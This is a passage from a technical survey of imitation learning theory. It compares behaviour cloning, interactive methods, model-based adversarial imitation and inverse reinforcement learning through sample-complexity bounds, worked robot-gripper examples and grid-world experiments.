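With a horizon of 200, the first loss rises to about 19 and the second to 0.2. In general, with a mistake rate of q per step, the loss is at most the smaller of T and qT². The qT² term reflects the compounding error for which cloning is known. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proved this bound in 2010, and *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) restates the argument.

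The quadratic bound motivated interactive methods such as DAgger, in which the learner acts, the expert gives the right action for each state the learner reaches, and the learner trains on those labels. DAgger's bound grows with μT, where μ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total loss if the expert takes over afterwards. In the example, μ is 100 if the cup breaks and 1 if the arm can catch it.

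Ross and Bagnell take the mistake rate q as given. The later results come from asking which mistakes the cloned policy is likely to still make after training on a given number of demonstrations.

### Counting bad episodes instead of bad steps

Two clones both make mistakes in 0.1% of steps over 100-step episodes. The first spreads them evenly, so about 9.5% of its episodes contain at least one. The second makes mistakes only when the cup has a lid, which happens in one episode in a thousand, and then it gets every step wrong. The classic bound on average loss is 10 for both, but the second clone can lose at most 100 in one episode out of a thousand, or 0.1 on average.

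A hundred demonstrations have a more than 99.99% chance of including a step on which the first clone disagrees with the expert, but only a 10% chance of including one for the second clone. Mistakes that remain after training therefore tend to occur in few episodes, which limits their effect on average performance.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) prove a theorem based on this idea in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* They study cloning with the log loss, which picks the policy π in a class Π that minimises the sum of −log π(a|s) over all recorded steps. This sum is the negative log-probability that π assigns to the expert's whole action sequences, so the method fits entire trajectories.

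Let d be the probability that the clone and the expert disagree at least once in an episode, and let R be the largest possible total reward. The clone's expected total reward is at most R·d below the expert's. For a deterministic expert, d is the same whether the expert or the clone is acting, because both follow the same path until they first disagree. A bound on d proved on the expert's states therefore also holds on the clone's, without an extra factor of T.

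If every policy in the class is deterministic, a policy with disagreement d fits all n demonstrations with probability (1−d)ⁿ. With probability at least 1−δ, every policy that still fits therefore has d of at most ln(|Π|/δ)/n, where |Π| is the number of policies. To cover random policies too, Foster and colleagues use the squared Hellinger distance between the two distributions of trajectories:

D² = Σ over trajectories ( √P_expert − √P_clone )²

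It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 2 if they do not overlap. Log-loss cloning keeps D² below 2 ln(|Π|/δ)/n, and a deterministic expert's lead over the clone is at most 4R·D². Combining the two gives

J(expert) − J(clone) ≤ 8R · ln(2|Π|/δ)/n

With a million policies, 1,000 demonstrations, δ = 0.05 and R = 1, the upper bound on the loss is 0.14. The horizon T does not appear explicitly in the bound. If the total reward is at most 1, keeping the loss to ε takes a number of demonstrations proportional to log|Π|/ε, however long the task is. If each step can earn a reward of up to 1, then R = T and the number of demonstrations needed grows linearly with the horizon.

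The theorem assumes that the expert's policy belongs to Π. The bound is independent of the horizon T only if log|Π| does not grow with T, which is reasonable when one network chooses the action at every step. If each step has a separately learned policy, log|Π| is a sum of T terms, and the bound has a factor of T again.

In experiments, Foster and colleagues gave the clone the same network architecture as the expert, so the first assumption held, and scaled the rewards to keep the total constant. Longer horizons did not significantly increase the loss on Walker2d, a simulated two-legged walker, or on the Atari game Beamrider. The loss did grow with length in a task of closing brackets in the right order. The expert networks for that task also had larger weights at greater lengths, which suggests that the policy was becoming more complex, though weight size is only a rough measure of complexity.

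### Why the tabular bound is still quadratic

Rajaraman and colleagues proved in 2020 that, with |S| states and n demonstrations, every learner loses at least a constant times |S|T²/n on some problem. Their policies are lookup tables with a separate entry for each state at each time step, so log|Π| grows with T and the two results agree.

In the worst-case example, one action in each state earns a reward of 1 and sends the learner to a new random state. Every other action leads to a dead state with no reward and no way out. Most states are rare, with probability 1/(n+1) each, so a given rare state has about a 37% chance of being absent from all n recordings at a given step. When a state is missing, an offline learner knows neither what the expert would do there nor what each action does, as *Minimax Optimal Online Imitation Learning via Replay Estimation* (2022) explains. The learner therefore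 makes mistakes at a rate of roughly |S|/n per step, and each mistake loses all reward for the rest of the episode.

If the expert followed one rule at all times, a state recorded at any step would reveal the right action for every step.

Querying the expert does not help in this construction. After a mistake the learner is in the dead state, where advice is useless, so the learner can do no better than follow the expert. When the expert is deterministic, cloning achieves the |S|T²/n rate, which makes it as good as any method, including DAgger, in the worst case. Rajaraman and colleagues also note that in Ross and Bagnell's example some policy with mistake rate q loses about qT², but a clone that has seen one demonstration of the task loses nothing, so the example does not show a limit on cloning.

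Foster and colleagues also prove a lower bound for policies that share one rule across steps. With two states, two actions and two candidate policies, every learner loses at least a constant times T/n on some problem, even if it can query the expert, knows the transitions and can recover from mistakes. No method can therefore improve on cloning's rate for every policy class. For particular classes, though, a learner that queries the expert can do much better than an offline one. In one two-step example, the expert's first action is very hard to predict, but a mistake is easy to correct at the second step. DAgger learns the correction in a few episodes, while an offline learner has to learn the complicated first step.

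### When the expert acts at random

A random expert can disagree with a second run of itself, so counting disagreements no longer works. Foster and colleagues instead bound the loss by roughly

√(σ² log|Π|/n) + R log|Π|/n

where σ² measures how much the expert's random choices affect its return. It is the expected sum, over the steps, of the squared difference between V(s) and Q(s,a) for the action taken, with both computed for the expert's own policy. If the only choice is a final one between a handle grasp worth 2 and a rim grasp worth 1, and the expert takes the handle 73% of the time, σ² is about 0.2.

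For small ε, the number of demonstrations needed is now proportional to σ² log|Π|/ε². Halving the loss takes four times as many demonstrations, compared with twice as many for a deterministic expert. The number still does not depend on the horizon T if the total reward is at most 1, because σ² cannot exceed R². If each step can earn up to 1, σ² can be as large as T², and Foster and colleagues prove that this quadratic growth in T is then unavoidable, even for a learner that queries the expert. If no single action changes the expert's expected return by more than a fixed amount, σ² grows only in proportion to T.

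### When no policy in the class matches the expert

The expert's policy is often not in the policy class. A human driver understands hand gestures that the car's sensors miss, and a human hand can make movements that a gripper can't.

Foster and colleagues bound the loss from cloning that minimises the number of wrong actions. If even the best policy in the class makes mistakes at a rate q per step, their bound contains a term RTq, which remains however much data is used. In the cup task with q = 0.001, this term is 10, and the actual loss is 4.9 if cups break. They avoid the factor of T only by using a stricter measure of misfit, the χ² divergence between whole trajectories, which is infinite if the expert ever takes an action to which the policy gives zero probability.

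A learner that has to make some mistakes needs to know which ones are most harmful. Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification*, argue that it can find out only by interacting with the environment. But this can take too long to be practical. They cite a 2024 result by Jia and colleagues in which finding a good policy takes a number of queries proportional to the size of the policy class, which can contain up to 2ᵀ policies. At T = 100, that could be about 10³⁰ queries.

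Their condition for avoiding this search is reward-agnostic policy completeness. Its error, ε_Π, is measured at the states the expert visits. It is the largest improvement on the learner's current policy that any choice of actions could bring, minus the largest improvement available within the policy class, for the worst current policy and the worst reward in the reward class.

Their algorithm, GUITAR, alternates between updating a reward that separates expert from learner and improving the policy. For the second step it places the learner directly in recorded states and works backwards from the end of the task, so it does not have to explore from the start. With unlimited demonstrations and K rounds, its loss is at most

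T·ε_Π + T²·ε_opt + T·√(ln|𝓡|/K)

where ε_opt is the error of the policy optimisation and |𝓡| is the number of candidate rewards. More computation and interaction reduce the last two terms but not the first.

Espinosa-Dice and colleagues describe the first term as linear in the horizon, in contrast to cloning, but this holds only if ε_Π stays constant as T grows. Since ε_Π counts the later consequences of an action, it can be as large as T. Suppose the gripper unavoidably fails in 0.1% of steps. If every failure breaks the cup, the average shortfall under the true reward is about 0.05 and the first term is about 5, no better than the clone's loss. If the gripper can learn to catch the cup, the shortfall is about 0.001 and the first term is about 0.1, while a clone that has never seen a catch would still lose about 4.9. Interaction therefore helps when the policy class contains a way to recover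 that the demonstrations do not show.

The choice of starting states also matters. A humanoid robot may be able to finish a backflip from the halfway point but never reach that point, so practising from there is wasted. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues prove that adding starting states from other recordings, such as a robot's own clumsy attempts, can reduce the data needed. The recordings have to cover the states visited by the best policy the learner can carry out.

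### When actions are continuous

The Hellinger argument works only if the clone usually matches the expert's action exactly. That is possible for a choice between handle and rim, but not for a motor command that can take any value. If the expert applies 2.000 volts and the clone applies 2.001, their actions differ in every episode. D² is then 2, and the bound of 4R·D² is larger than any possible loss.

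Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that a learner's error when acting can grow exponentially with the number of steps, T. In their main theorem, the dynamics and the expert are smooth and deterministic, and the effect of any disturbance fades exponentially, both under the expert's control and with no control. The learner sees only expert demonstrations and must return a smooth policy that depends on the current state, with any added noise independent of that state. For some such problems, the learner's error when acting is at least a constant times 1.05ᵀ times the best achievable error on the expert's data, up to a cap. At T = 100, 1.05ᵀ is about 130.

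The proof uses two systems whose states have two main coordinates. The demonstrations show how the expert reacts to the second coordinate, where the two systems and their experts are identical. In one version of the construction, if a policy matches the expert on the second coordinate, an error in the first coordinate is multiplied at each step by 1.5 + a in one system and by a − 0.875 in the other, where a is the strength of the policy's reaction to the first coordinate. These two factors always differ by 2.375, so they cannot both lie between −1 and 1. Whatever a the learner picks, the error grows by at least about 19% per step in one of the systems.

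Each expert uses the value of a that cancels the error in its own system, but the recordings do not show which system is the real one. Both systems are stable without control, but the first is so only because its two coordinates are coupled, and copying the expert on the second coordinate removes that coupling. The policy must then react to the first coordinate to keep the first system stable, but any reaction strong enough to do so makes the second system unstable. The first small error comes from a second group of starting states, where the expert's action is a complicated function of the state.

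In a simulation of this construction, the clone's error when acting rose during training while its error on held-out demonstrations fell. Random actions did better than every learned policy.

The theorem places conditions on the final policy and the data but not on the algorithm, so it also covers inverse reinforcement learning and offline reinforcement learning from expert demonstrations alone. Inferring a reward does not help by itself, but knowing the dynamics does, because the learner can then reject every policy that makes the system unstable. In the two-system example, a single transition recorded away from the expert's path would identify the system. A separate transition set, which cloning cannot use, could therefore help a great deal here. Simchowitz and colleagues leave open how much of this data is needed.

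The growth is a worst case and need not occur for every robot. Foster and colleagues found no such growth in the policies they cloned for Walker2d, which also has continuous actions.

### Ways around the exponential bound

A simpler system shows why the restrictions on the policy matter. The next error is the action plus either 1.1x or −1.1x, where x is the current error and the sign is unknown. A smooth policy with a fixed reaction fails for one of the signs. A policy that alternates between the actions −1.1x and +1.1x removes the error within two steps for either sign. A policy with memory can infer the sign from one transition, which amounts to learning a very small transition model while acting.

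In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) prove guarantees for two methods that robotics engineers already use. Two of them, Pfrommer and Simchowitz, also worked on the negative result.

In action chunking, the policy predicts several actions at once and carries them out without observing the state in between. If the system is stable without control, errors fade during a sufficiently long chunk, and the harmful feedback acts less often. This stability is plausible when the actions are target positions that a fast low-level controller tracks, but less so when they are raw motor commands.

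For systems that are unstable without control, Simchowitz and colleagues prove a stronger limit. If the state has enough dimensions, the error can grow as 2ᵀ, up to a cap, for every kind of policy, including one with memory. Only different data can help, so Zhang and colleagues add random noise to the expert's actions during some demonstrations to record how the expert corrects small deviations. This requires the expert's own control to be stable, but the expert never has to label the learner's states. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, adding enough noise worked about as well as more elaborate iterative methods.

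| System without control | Demonstrations | Policy | Possible growth of error with T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Ordinary | Smooth, one action at a time | At least 1.05ᵀ, up to a cap |
| Stable | Ordinary | Long enough chunks | Not exponential |
| Unstable | Ordinary | Any | At least 2ᵀ, up to a cap |
| Unstable, but stable under the expert | Some with added noise | Smooth | Not exponential |

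### Why cloning has no model error, and what it gives up

The probability of a trajectory is a product of the policy's action probabilities and the environment's transition probabilities. The transition probabilities are the same for every candidate policy, so they cancel when behaviour cloning compares likelihoods, and the method doesn't need to estimate them.

The 2026 analysis by Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour gives another explanation. They prove that log-loss cloning over a class of policies is equivalent to min-max IRL with the rewards β log π(a|s), even for a finite set of recordings. With β = 1, the soft value of every state under this reward is

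V(s) = log Σₐ π(a|s) = log 1 = 0

The expected value of the next state is then zero under any transition model, so an error in the model cannot affect the policy.

If every state has the same value, the values provide no basis for choosing between states. When a cup slips off-centre, a planner with a good reward and transition model can compare several ways of regaining its grip, while a behaviour-cloned policy trained only on centred cups has to rely on whatever its network extrapolates from them.

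Rajaraman and colleagues calculate how much knowing the exact transitions reduces the worst-case loss in the tabular setting with a deterministic expert. Their algorithm, MIMIC-MD, copies the expert in every state recorded in one half of the demonstrations. On trajectories that leave those states, it chooses actions so that its visits match the frequencies in the other half, using the known transitions to compute where each policy would lead. This lowers the worst-case loss from |S|T²/n to |S|T^(3/2)/n, ignoring constants, and no method can get below |S|T/n. At T = 100, this is a 10-fold improvement, and the lower bound allows at most a 100-fold one. An approximate model also works, but its error adds to the loss. A learner that has to estimate the transitions needs data or trials to do so, as in *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning*, where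 the number of demonstrations needed depends on the size of the reward class instead of the policy class.

Cloning's guarantee also holds only in the environment where the expert was recorded. In the earlier gamble, the clone gambled just as often after the odds changed. Similarly, a robot arm trained by cloning demonstrations with dry cups would use the same grip on wet ones, and more demonstrations with dry cups would only make it copy that grip more exactly.

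## Proofs: how many demonstrations and trials reward-and-model learning needs

Behaviour cloning needs only demonstrations, but a learner that infers a reward and learns a transition model by acting also needs trials in the real environment. *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* bounds how many of each the algorithm MB-AIL needs.

Shangzhe Li, Dongruo Zhou and Weitong Zhang consider episodes of T steps with a total reward between 0 and 1. The learner has n demonstrations and K trials but never sees a reward. It must find a policy whose return is at most ε below the expert's under every reward in a class 𝓡.

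### One round of MB-AIL

MB-AIL starts with random actions and a reward of zero everywhere. It then repeats four steps:

1. Run the current policy once in the real environment and store the trajectory.
2. Choose a reward that gives the demonstrations a high total and the learner's own trajectories a low one.
3. Collect every transition model that explains the stored trials almost as well as the best-fitting model does.
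4. Search all policies and all models in this set for the pair with the highest predicted return under the new reward, and adopt that policy.

The final policy picks one of the K policies at random at the start of each episode.

If step 2 considered only the latest trajectory, the reward could swing back and forth. For example, after a policy that grips too hard, the reward would penalise only grip force, and the next policy might grip gently but lift too low. Li, Zhou and Zhang therefore use a no-regret method called follow-the-regularised-leader, which picks the reward that has performed best over all rounds so far, with an extra term that discourages sudden changes. Its average error relative to the best fixed reward shrinks as 1/√K.

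In step 3, a model stays in the set if its log-likelihood is within 4 log(K|𝓟|/δ) of the best, where K is the number of planned trials, |𝓟| is the number of candidate models and δ is the allowed probability of failure. With 10,000 planned trials, a million models and δ = 0.05, this margin is about 104. Suppose every trial includes one rim grasp and a tenth of these grasps slip. After 1,000 trials, the set still contains models with slip probabilities from about 2% to 29%. After 10,000 trials, the range narrows to about 6% to 15%.

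Step 4 assumes the best case, so early on the planner treats a rim grasp as if it slipped only 2% of the time. Most of the offline methods described earlier avoid or penalise uncertain actions, because they have no way to check an optimistic prediction. MB-AIL can check it in later trials. If the prediction is right, the policy is good. If the grasp slips more often than predicted, MB-AIL removes the overly optimistic models from the set.

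No computer can carry out step 4 exactly for a large model class. The practical version trains seven neural networks, generates a rollout from each, and keeps the one with the highest predicted reward. It also fits the networks to transitions from the demonstrations, which the theoretical version does not use to fit its model.

### What the demonstrations and the trials pay for

Let L(r) be the expert's lead over the current policy under reward r, and let r_k be the reward that MB-AIL chose in round k. Then

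L(r) = [L(r) − L(r_k)] + L(r_k)

The bracket is the reward error. The no-regret method keeps its average small, apart from sampling errors in the totals it compares.

The expert's lead under r_k, L(r_k), depends on the transition model. The true model is very likely to be in the set, and when it is, the planner's optimistic prediction is at least as high as the expert's true return under r_k. The lead therefore cannot exceed the difference between the planner's predicted return for its own policy and that policy's true return. The learner's trials visit the states that determine this difference, so the proof does not need an accurate model of the states the expert visits.

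Theorem 5.1 bounds the average lead. If σ² stands for the largest variance of the total reward under any candidate policy, the bound is, ignoring constants and some logarithms,

√(σ_E² log N_R / n) + (log N_R)/n

from the demonstrations, plus

√(σ² d_E log N_P / K) + √(σ² log N_R / K) + (d_E log N_P + log N_R)/K + 1/√K

from the trials.

σ_E² is the variance of the expert's total reward between episodes, for whichever reward in 𝓡 makes it largest. Because totals lie between 0 and 1, neither variance can exceed 0.25. An expert reaches that maximum if half its episodes earn 1 and the others earn 0.

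N_R is the number of rewards needed for every reward in 𝓡 to be close to one of them. If a reward has ten weights and each can take 100 values, there are 100¹⁰ possible rewards, and the natural logarithm of that number is about 46. N_P measures the size of the class of transition models in a similar way.

The eluder dimension d_E is the length of the longest list of state-action pairs in which, at each new pair, some candidate model is clearly wrong although it was almost right on all the earlier ones. If 500 state-action pairs have unrelated slip probabilities, observing one doesn't help predict another, so d_E is roughly 500. If one unknown friction coefficient determines them all, a few grasps may be enough to predict the rest.

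The final 1/√K comes from the no-regret method. It does not depend on the size of any class.

To bring the average lead down to ε, the following numbers are enough, again ignoring constants and some logarithms:

n = σ_E² log N_R/ε² + log N_R/ε

K = (1 + σ² d_E log N_P + σ² log N_R)/ε² + (d_E log N_P + log N_R)/ε

The learner therefore uses demonstrations only to learn the reward, and trials mainly to learn the transition model. If both variances are 0.25, log N_R = 20, log N_P = 100, d_E = 10 and ε = 0.1, the formulas give 700 demonstrations and 35,800 trials. Of those trials, 35,000 are for the model, 700 for the reward and 100 for the no-regret method.

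If the class contains only one reward, log N_R is zero and the learner needs no demonstrations, because the problem is ordinary reinforcement learning. If every candidate policy and model is deterministic, both variances are zero, and the number of demonstrations grows as 1/ε. The number of trials also grows as 1/ε, apart from the 1/ε² due to the no-regret method.

### Comparison with cloning

Li, Zhou and Zhang compare their demonstration bound with the one that Foster and colleagues proved for cloning:

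| Expert | Transitions | Cloning | MB-AIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Random | σ² log\|Π\|/ε² | σ² log N_R/ε² |
| Random | Deterministic | σ² log\|Π\|/ε² | σ² log N_R/ε² |
| Deterministic | Random | log\|Π\|/ε | σ² log N_R/ε² |
| Deterministic | Deterministic | log\|Π\|/ε | log N_R/ε |

The symbol σ² has a different meaning in each column. For cloning, it measures how much the expert's random choices affect its return, while for MB-AIL it also includes the effect of randomness in the transitions.

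This explains why the two methods differ most for a deterministic expert in a random world. Suppose the expert always grasps the cup by the rim, and the cup slips half the time, which reduces the total reward from 1 to 0. Every recording shows the same action, so cloning can copy it. MB-AIL instead trains a policy to match the expert's average totals, and 50 recordings determine the success rate only to within about 0.07. Getting within 0.01 would take about 2,500 recordings.

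Li, Zhou and Zhang interpret this as a fundamental difference between copying actions and matching occupancies. But MIMIC-MD, the tabular algorithm described earlier, matches occupancies only where it has no expert action to copy, and the number of demonstrations it needs grows as 1/ε even when transitions are random. Li, Zhou and Zhang regard such rates as specific to tabular problems.

Suppose σ² = 0.25, log N_R = 20 and log|Π| = 200, still with a deterministic expert and random transitions. Ignoring constants, the leading terms are:

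| Target error ε | Cloning, 200/ε | MB-AIL, 5/ε² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2,000 | 500 |
| 0.025 | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| 0.01 | 20,000 | 50,000 |

MB-AIL's demonstration bound is smaller than cloning's only for target errors above 0.025. Including MB-AIL's 20/ε term raises this threshold to about 0.028. If MB-AIL's hidden constant were ten times larger than cloning's, the threshold would be 0.25. The table also leaves out MB-AIL's trials, which cloning does not need.

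The example assumes that the reward class is much smaller than the policy class, which isn't always true. With 100 states and five actions, there are 5¹⁰⁰ deterministic policies, so log|Π| is about 161. If the reward can take any of ten values for each state and action, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ reward functions, and the logarithm of that number is about 1,151. Inferring a reward reduces the number of possibilities only if the designer knows enough to restrict the reward class, for example to functions of a few features.

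These tables contain only upper bounds, so, like the limits on lost return, they can't be used to rank the methods. Proving that one method needs fewer demonstrations than another requires a lower bound for the worse method that is higher than the upper bound for the better one.

### Which costs are unavoidable

To prove lower bounds, Li, Zhou and Zhang construct a family of problems that work like a lock with a row of switches and a lever. Each episode starts with a random pattern of plus and minus signs. The switches change the chance of entering a rewarding state, but that chance is always near one half. A learner that fails to enter earns nothing for the rest of the episode. In the rewarding state, the reward at each step depends on the pattern and the lever. A hidden vector μ determines the best switch settings, and another, θ, the best lever position for each pattern. The expert favours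 the right settings only slightly.

Trials never show rewards, so the learner can find out about θ only from the demonstrations. It can find out about μ from its own successes and failures at getting in, but also from the expert's switch settings. The resulting lower bounds are, up to constants,

n ≥ σ_E²/ε²

K ≥ σ² (log|𝓟|)² e^(−n)/ε²

The printed proof of the demonstration bound has a faulty constant, which is negative because it includes ½ − ln 2. The 1/ε² rate does not depend on that proof, because Foster and colleagues had already established it for random experts.

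Li, Zhou and Zhang conclude that MB-AIL's use of trials is optimal up to logarithmic factors when there are few demonstrations. This range is narrow because the formula for trials contains the factor e^(−n). With σ² = 0.25, log|𝓟| = 100 and ε = 0.001, the formula gives 2.5 billion trials without demonstrations, but less than one trial with 22 demonstrations. For the same ε, the bound on demonstrations is about 250,000. The full theorem has another trial term that shrinks more slowly with n, but in this example it is also negligible by then.

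The two bounds come from different versions of the lock, one with hard-to-learn switches and one with a hard-to-learn lever. An algorithm that has to handle both versions needs the 250,000 demonstrations, and with that many, the trial bound is at most one. The theorem therefore does not show that a learner with enough demonstrations also needs many trials.

For demonstrations, the upper bound exceeds the lower bound by a factor of log N_R, which is 20 in the example. Cloning a random expert has a similar gap of log|Π|. Li, Zhou and Zhang note that closing such gaps is an open problem even for tabular tasks. MB-AIL's advantage at large errors in the crossover example comes from the difference between 20 and 200, neither of which appears in these general lower bounds.

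### If the classes leave out the truth

MB-AIL's guarantee assumes that the reward class contains the true reward, the model class contains the true transitions, and the policy class contains the optimal policy.

The argument for optimism fails if the set of candidate models doesn't include the true transitions. Suppose wet cups slip more often than dry ones, but every candidate model gives both the same slip rate. With more trials, the set narrows around an average rate that is wrong for both. The planner's predicted return can then be lower than the expert's true return, so the gap between the planner's predicted and actual returns no longer limits how far the expert can outperform it.

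Li, Zhou and Zhang tested a small misspecification in a grid of 81 cells. They chose some cells at random and, in the learner's value updates, treated every move into them as a move to the starting corner. The learner performed well when there were few such cells and worse as their number increased. But it was a simple table-based learner without MB-AIL's set of models or optimistic search, so the test gives little information about how MB-AIL would behave.

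### Learning the reward when the transitions are known

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour allow misspecification only in the reward. Their learner uses the true transitions to compute the soft-optimal policy for each reward, so their bounds have no term for model error.

Maximum-likelihood IRL is cloning restricted to policies that are soft-optimal for some reward in the class. With finite data and random transitions it differs from min-max IRL, as described earlier, and one equation gives the size of the difference. For a single trajectory and a reward r,

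(best return under r, including entropy) − (the trajectory's return under r) + luck = −β Σₜ log π_r(aₜ|sₜ)

The left side without the luck term is the min-max loss, and the right side is β times the negative log-likelihood. At each step, luck is the value of the state that followed minus the value expected beforehand. It is zero if the start and the transitions are deterministic, so the two methods then agree. With random transitions, it averages to zero over infinitely many recordings but usually not over fifty.

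For example, suppose a held cup is worth 3, a slipped one 0, and a rim grasp slips 10% of the time. The expected value is 2.7, so luck (the actual value minus the expected value) is 0.3 when the grasp holds and −2.7 when it slips. If 50 recorded grasps include five slips, average luck is zero. If they include only three, it is 0.12. Min-max IRL treats the two extra successes as evidence of the expert's preferences and raises the reward for holding the cup. Maximum likelihood uses only the actions, which are the same in both cases.

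The luck term also makes the likelihood problem nonconvex. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give a two-step example with one recorded trajectory, in which the negative log-likelihood is 1.29 for one reward, 1.48 for another and 1.64 halfway between them. A search that starts at the worse reward may have to pass over this hump to reach the better one, but the min-max loss has no such humps.

For rewards that are weighted sums of d features, they prove that min-max IRL satisfies, ignoring constants and a term in 1/n²,

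KL(expert, learned policy) ≤ KL(expert, best policy in the class) + d*/(βn)

once n is large enough. Here KL is the divergence between whole trajectories, "best" means the policy with the smallest divergence, and d* is an effective number of features. Misspecification therefore leaves a fixed error, and the rest shrinks as 1/n, while earlier results for IRL had 1/√n.

This faster rate is consistent with the 1/ε² in the table for random experts, because KL divergence behaves like a squared distance. If the total reward is between 0 and 1, a divergence of 0.02 limits the difference in return to 0.1. Limiting the difference to 0.01 requires a divergence of 0.0002, which takes 100 times as many demonstrations.

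If the expert is soft-optimal for a reward in the class and transitions are deterministic, d* is βd. Random transitions increase it. Suppose that in the earlier gamble β = 1, the expert gambles half the time, and only the prize is unknown. Then d* is 1 if the gamble always wins, 3 if it wins half the time, and 19 if it wins 10% of the time. Min-max IRL estimates the prize from the number of wins, which depends on luck, while maximum likelihood uses the number of gambles and has an effective dimension of 1 in all three cases. With many demonstrations, min-max IRL therefore needs about 3 times as many as maximum likelihood for the same accuracy in the second case, and about 19 times as many in the third.

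MB-AIL has the same weakness when the expert is deterministic and the world is random. The gamble shows that this weakness comes from matching average totals and is not inherent to inferring a reward.

Random transitions can also raise the number of demonstrations needed before the 1/n rate applies. In the worst case, the part of this threshold that comes from the total size of the features grows with the square of the horizon.

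Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove that no method can reduce the squared error in the reward weights below a constant times βd/n, even when given the approximate true weights. They measure this error by how much it changes the loss, so errors that do not affect the policy do not count. With deterministic transitions and a reward class that contains a reward explaining the expert, this lower bound matches the upper bound up to logarithmic factors, so the error's growth with the number of features is unavoidable. With random transitions, it is unknown whether any algorithm is both practical to compute and as accurate as the data allow.

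Cloning has the same d/n rate when the logarithm of the policy is, up to normalisation, a weighted sum of d features. The number of demonstrations needed then doesn't favour either method, and the better choice depends on whether the expert fits the policy class or the reward class. For example, a person who carries cups by a simple habit may fit a small policy class but no reward in the designer's class, while a person with a few simple goals may need a complicated policy to achieve them.

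Replacing the true transitions with a learned model would bring back the distortions described earlier, and more demonstrations would not remove them.

### One transition model for many tasks

A kitchen robot may have to carry cups, stack plates and open drawers, all under the same physics. In *World Action Planner*, Zhang, Huang and Du (2026) study when sharing physics across tasks favours planning over imitation. They consider |𝓒| tasks with the same states, actions and transitions but different rewards, which now range from 0 to 1 at each step. Each learner gets K episodes and decides in advance how many to use on each task. The imitation learner sees an expert's actions, while the planner has no expert but can explore freely and calculate the reward for any task.

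For |S| states and |A| actions, the planner's loss on every task is at most about

√(T⁵|S|²|A|/K)

which does not depend on the number of tasks. Every transition it records improves one model that serves all of them. For any imitation learner, there is a set of tasks on which its average loss is at least about

min(T, T|S||𝓒|/K)

In the proof, the state never changes during an episode, and the right action for each state is random and independent across tasks. A demonstration of one task therefore gives no information about another, and each task has only K/|𝓒| demonstrations on average.

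This theorem compares an upper bound for planning with a lower bound for imitation, so it can show that planning needs fewer episodes, but only when the number of tasks exceeds about T⁴|S||A|/ε. With 10 steps, 100 states, five actions and an allowed loss of 1 out of 10, the threshold is five million tasks, ignoring constants. Zhang and colleagues argue that a robot in a single workspace with an open-ended list of jobs meets this condition. They also conclude that imitation is better when there are few tasks, but their bounds do not prove this, because the planner may need far fewer episodes than its upper bound.

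The planner has an advantage in the proof because it can calculate rewards. Telling the imitation learner the exact transitions would not help it, since the state never changes. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that if the planner had to learn each task's reward separately from samples, it would face the same lower bound. Their robot system avoids this by using a vision-language model, which interprets images and text, to judge whether a predicted outcome completes the task.

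A learner that infers rewards from demonstrations has no such judge. It can use the same transition model for several tasks, but it still needs demonstrations for each task unless the rewards have something in common. Reusing the model may also require a method other than MB-AIL. MB-AIL uses its current reward to guide its trials, so trials for carrying cups may reveal little about drawers, whereas the planner in the theorem explores without any reward.

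Zhang and colleagues also consider tasks whose rewards are related. Each task has a known numerical description, and the expected reward is linear both in that description and in features of the state and action. The planner can then learn from noisy reward samples on some tasks and predict the reward for the rest. In one example, the best action changes 2|A| times as the description varies. A policy that scores actions with a polynomial in the description of degree below |A| cannot follow all these changes, however many demonstrations it learns from. A more flexible policy could, so the result does not apply to imitation in general.

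## Experiments on fixed data

A poor score in an offline experiment can come from the reward, the transition model or the planning, and the score alone does not show which. Ahn and colleagues used OffSim to learn a reward and a transition model for the running task HalfCheetah, and trained policies inside that model with three standard reinforcement learning algorithms. Soft actor-critic scored 11,620, DDPG scored 10,766 and PPO scored 297. They attribute PPO's failure to the five-step rollouts, because PPO learns from full trajectories. The method for learning the reward and the model was the same for all three algorithms, but someone who saw only PPO's score could easily have blamed the reward or the model.

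To measure reward error or model error, an experiment has to change one of the two and hold the other fixed. Few of the offline experiments do this.

### Grid worlds with known answers

Herman and colleagues tested SERD, which also uses the expert's actions as evidence about transitions, on a grid made from a satellite image. The agent can stay put or move in four directions. On open ground a move succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise veers left or right. In forest it succeeds with probability 0.3, so the expert must weigh shortcuts through the trees against longer but safer routes. The reward has two features, image brightness (which favours roads) and whether the agent is at the goal, each with a weight of 6. The learner had to estimate these two weights and 45 transition parameters from demonstrations alone.

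The main baseline was ordinary maximum-causal-entropy IRL with transitions estimated from the recorded next states. It used the same features, demonstrations and assumptions about the expert as SERD, so the comparison isolates whether the expert's actions help to correct the transition model. SERD's transitions and policy were both closer to the true ones, and SERD needed far fewer demonstrations to fit well. Herman and colleagues plot these results without giving numbers, so the size of the gain is hard to state.

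The evidence about the reward is less direct, because none of their measures compares the learned weights with the true ones. In a second test, they applied the learned reward and transition model to another satellite image, and SERD again predicted the expert's behaviour better than the baselines. Because they transferred both together, the test does not show whether the reward or the transition model produced the improvement. The conditions also favoured SERD, since the simulated expert was soft-optimal and knew the true transitions.

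Wei and colleagues varied the prior in their simultaneous method, BM-IRL, by training it with three values of λ, the weight on predicting recorded next states. For comparison, they trained a two-stage learner with the same reward update but a fixed transition model. The expert crosses a 5-by-5 grid to the upper right corner, and each learner is given 100 trajectories of 50 steps. Each learner represents its reward as target probabilities for the 25 cells, and the true reward puts all the probability on that corner.

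| Learner | Probability on the goal corner | Goal corner and its two neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Two-stage | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| BM-IRL, λ = 0.001 | 0.21 | 0.39 |
| BM-IRL, λ = 0.5 | 0.43 | 0.91 |
| BM-IRL, λ = 10 | 0.41 | 0.89 |

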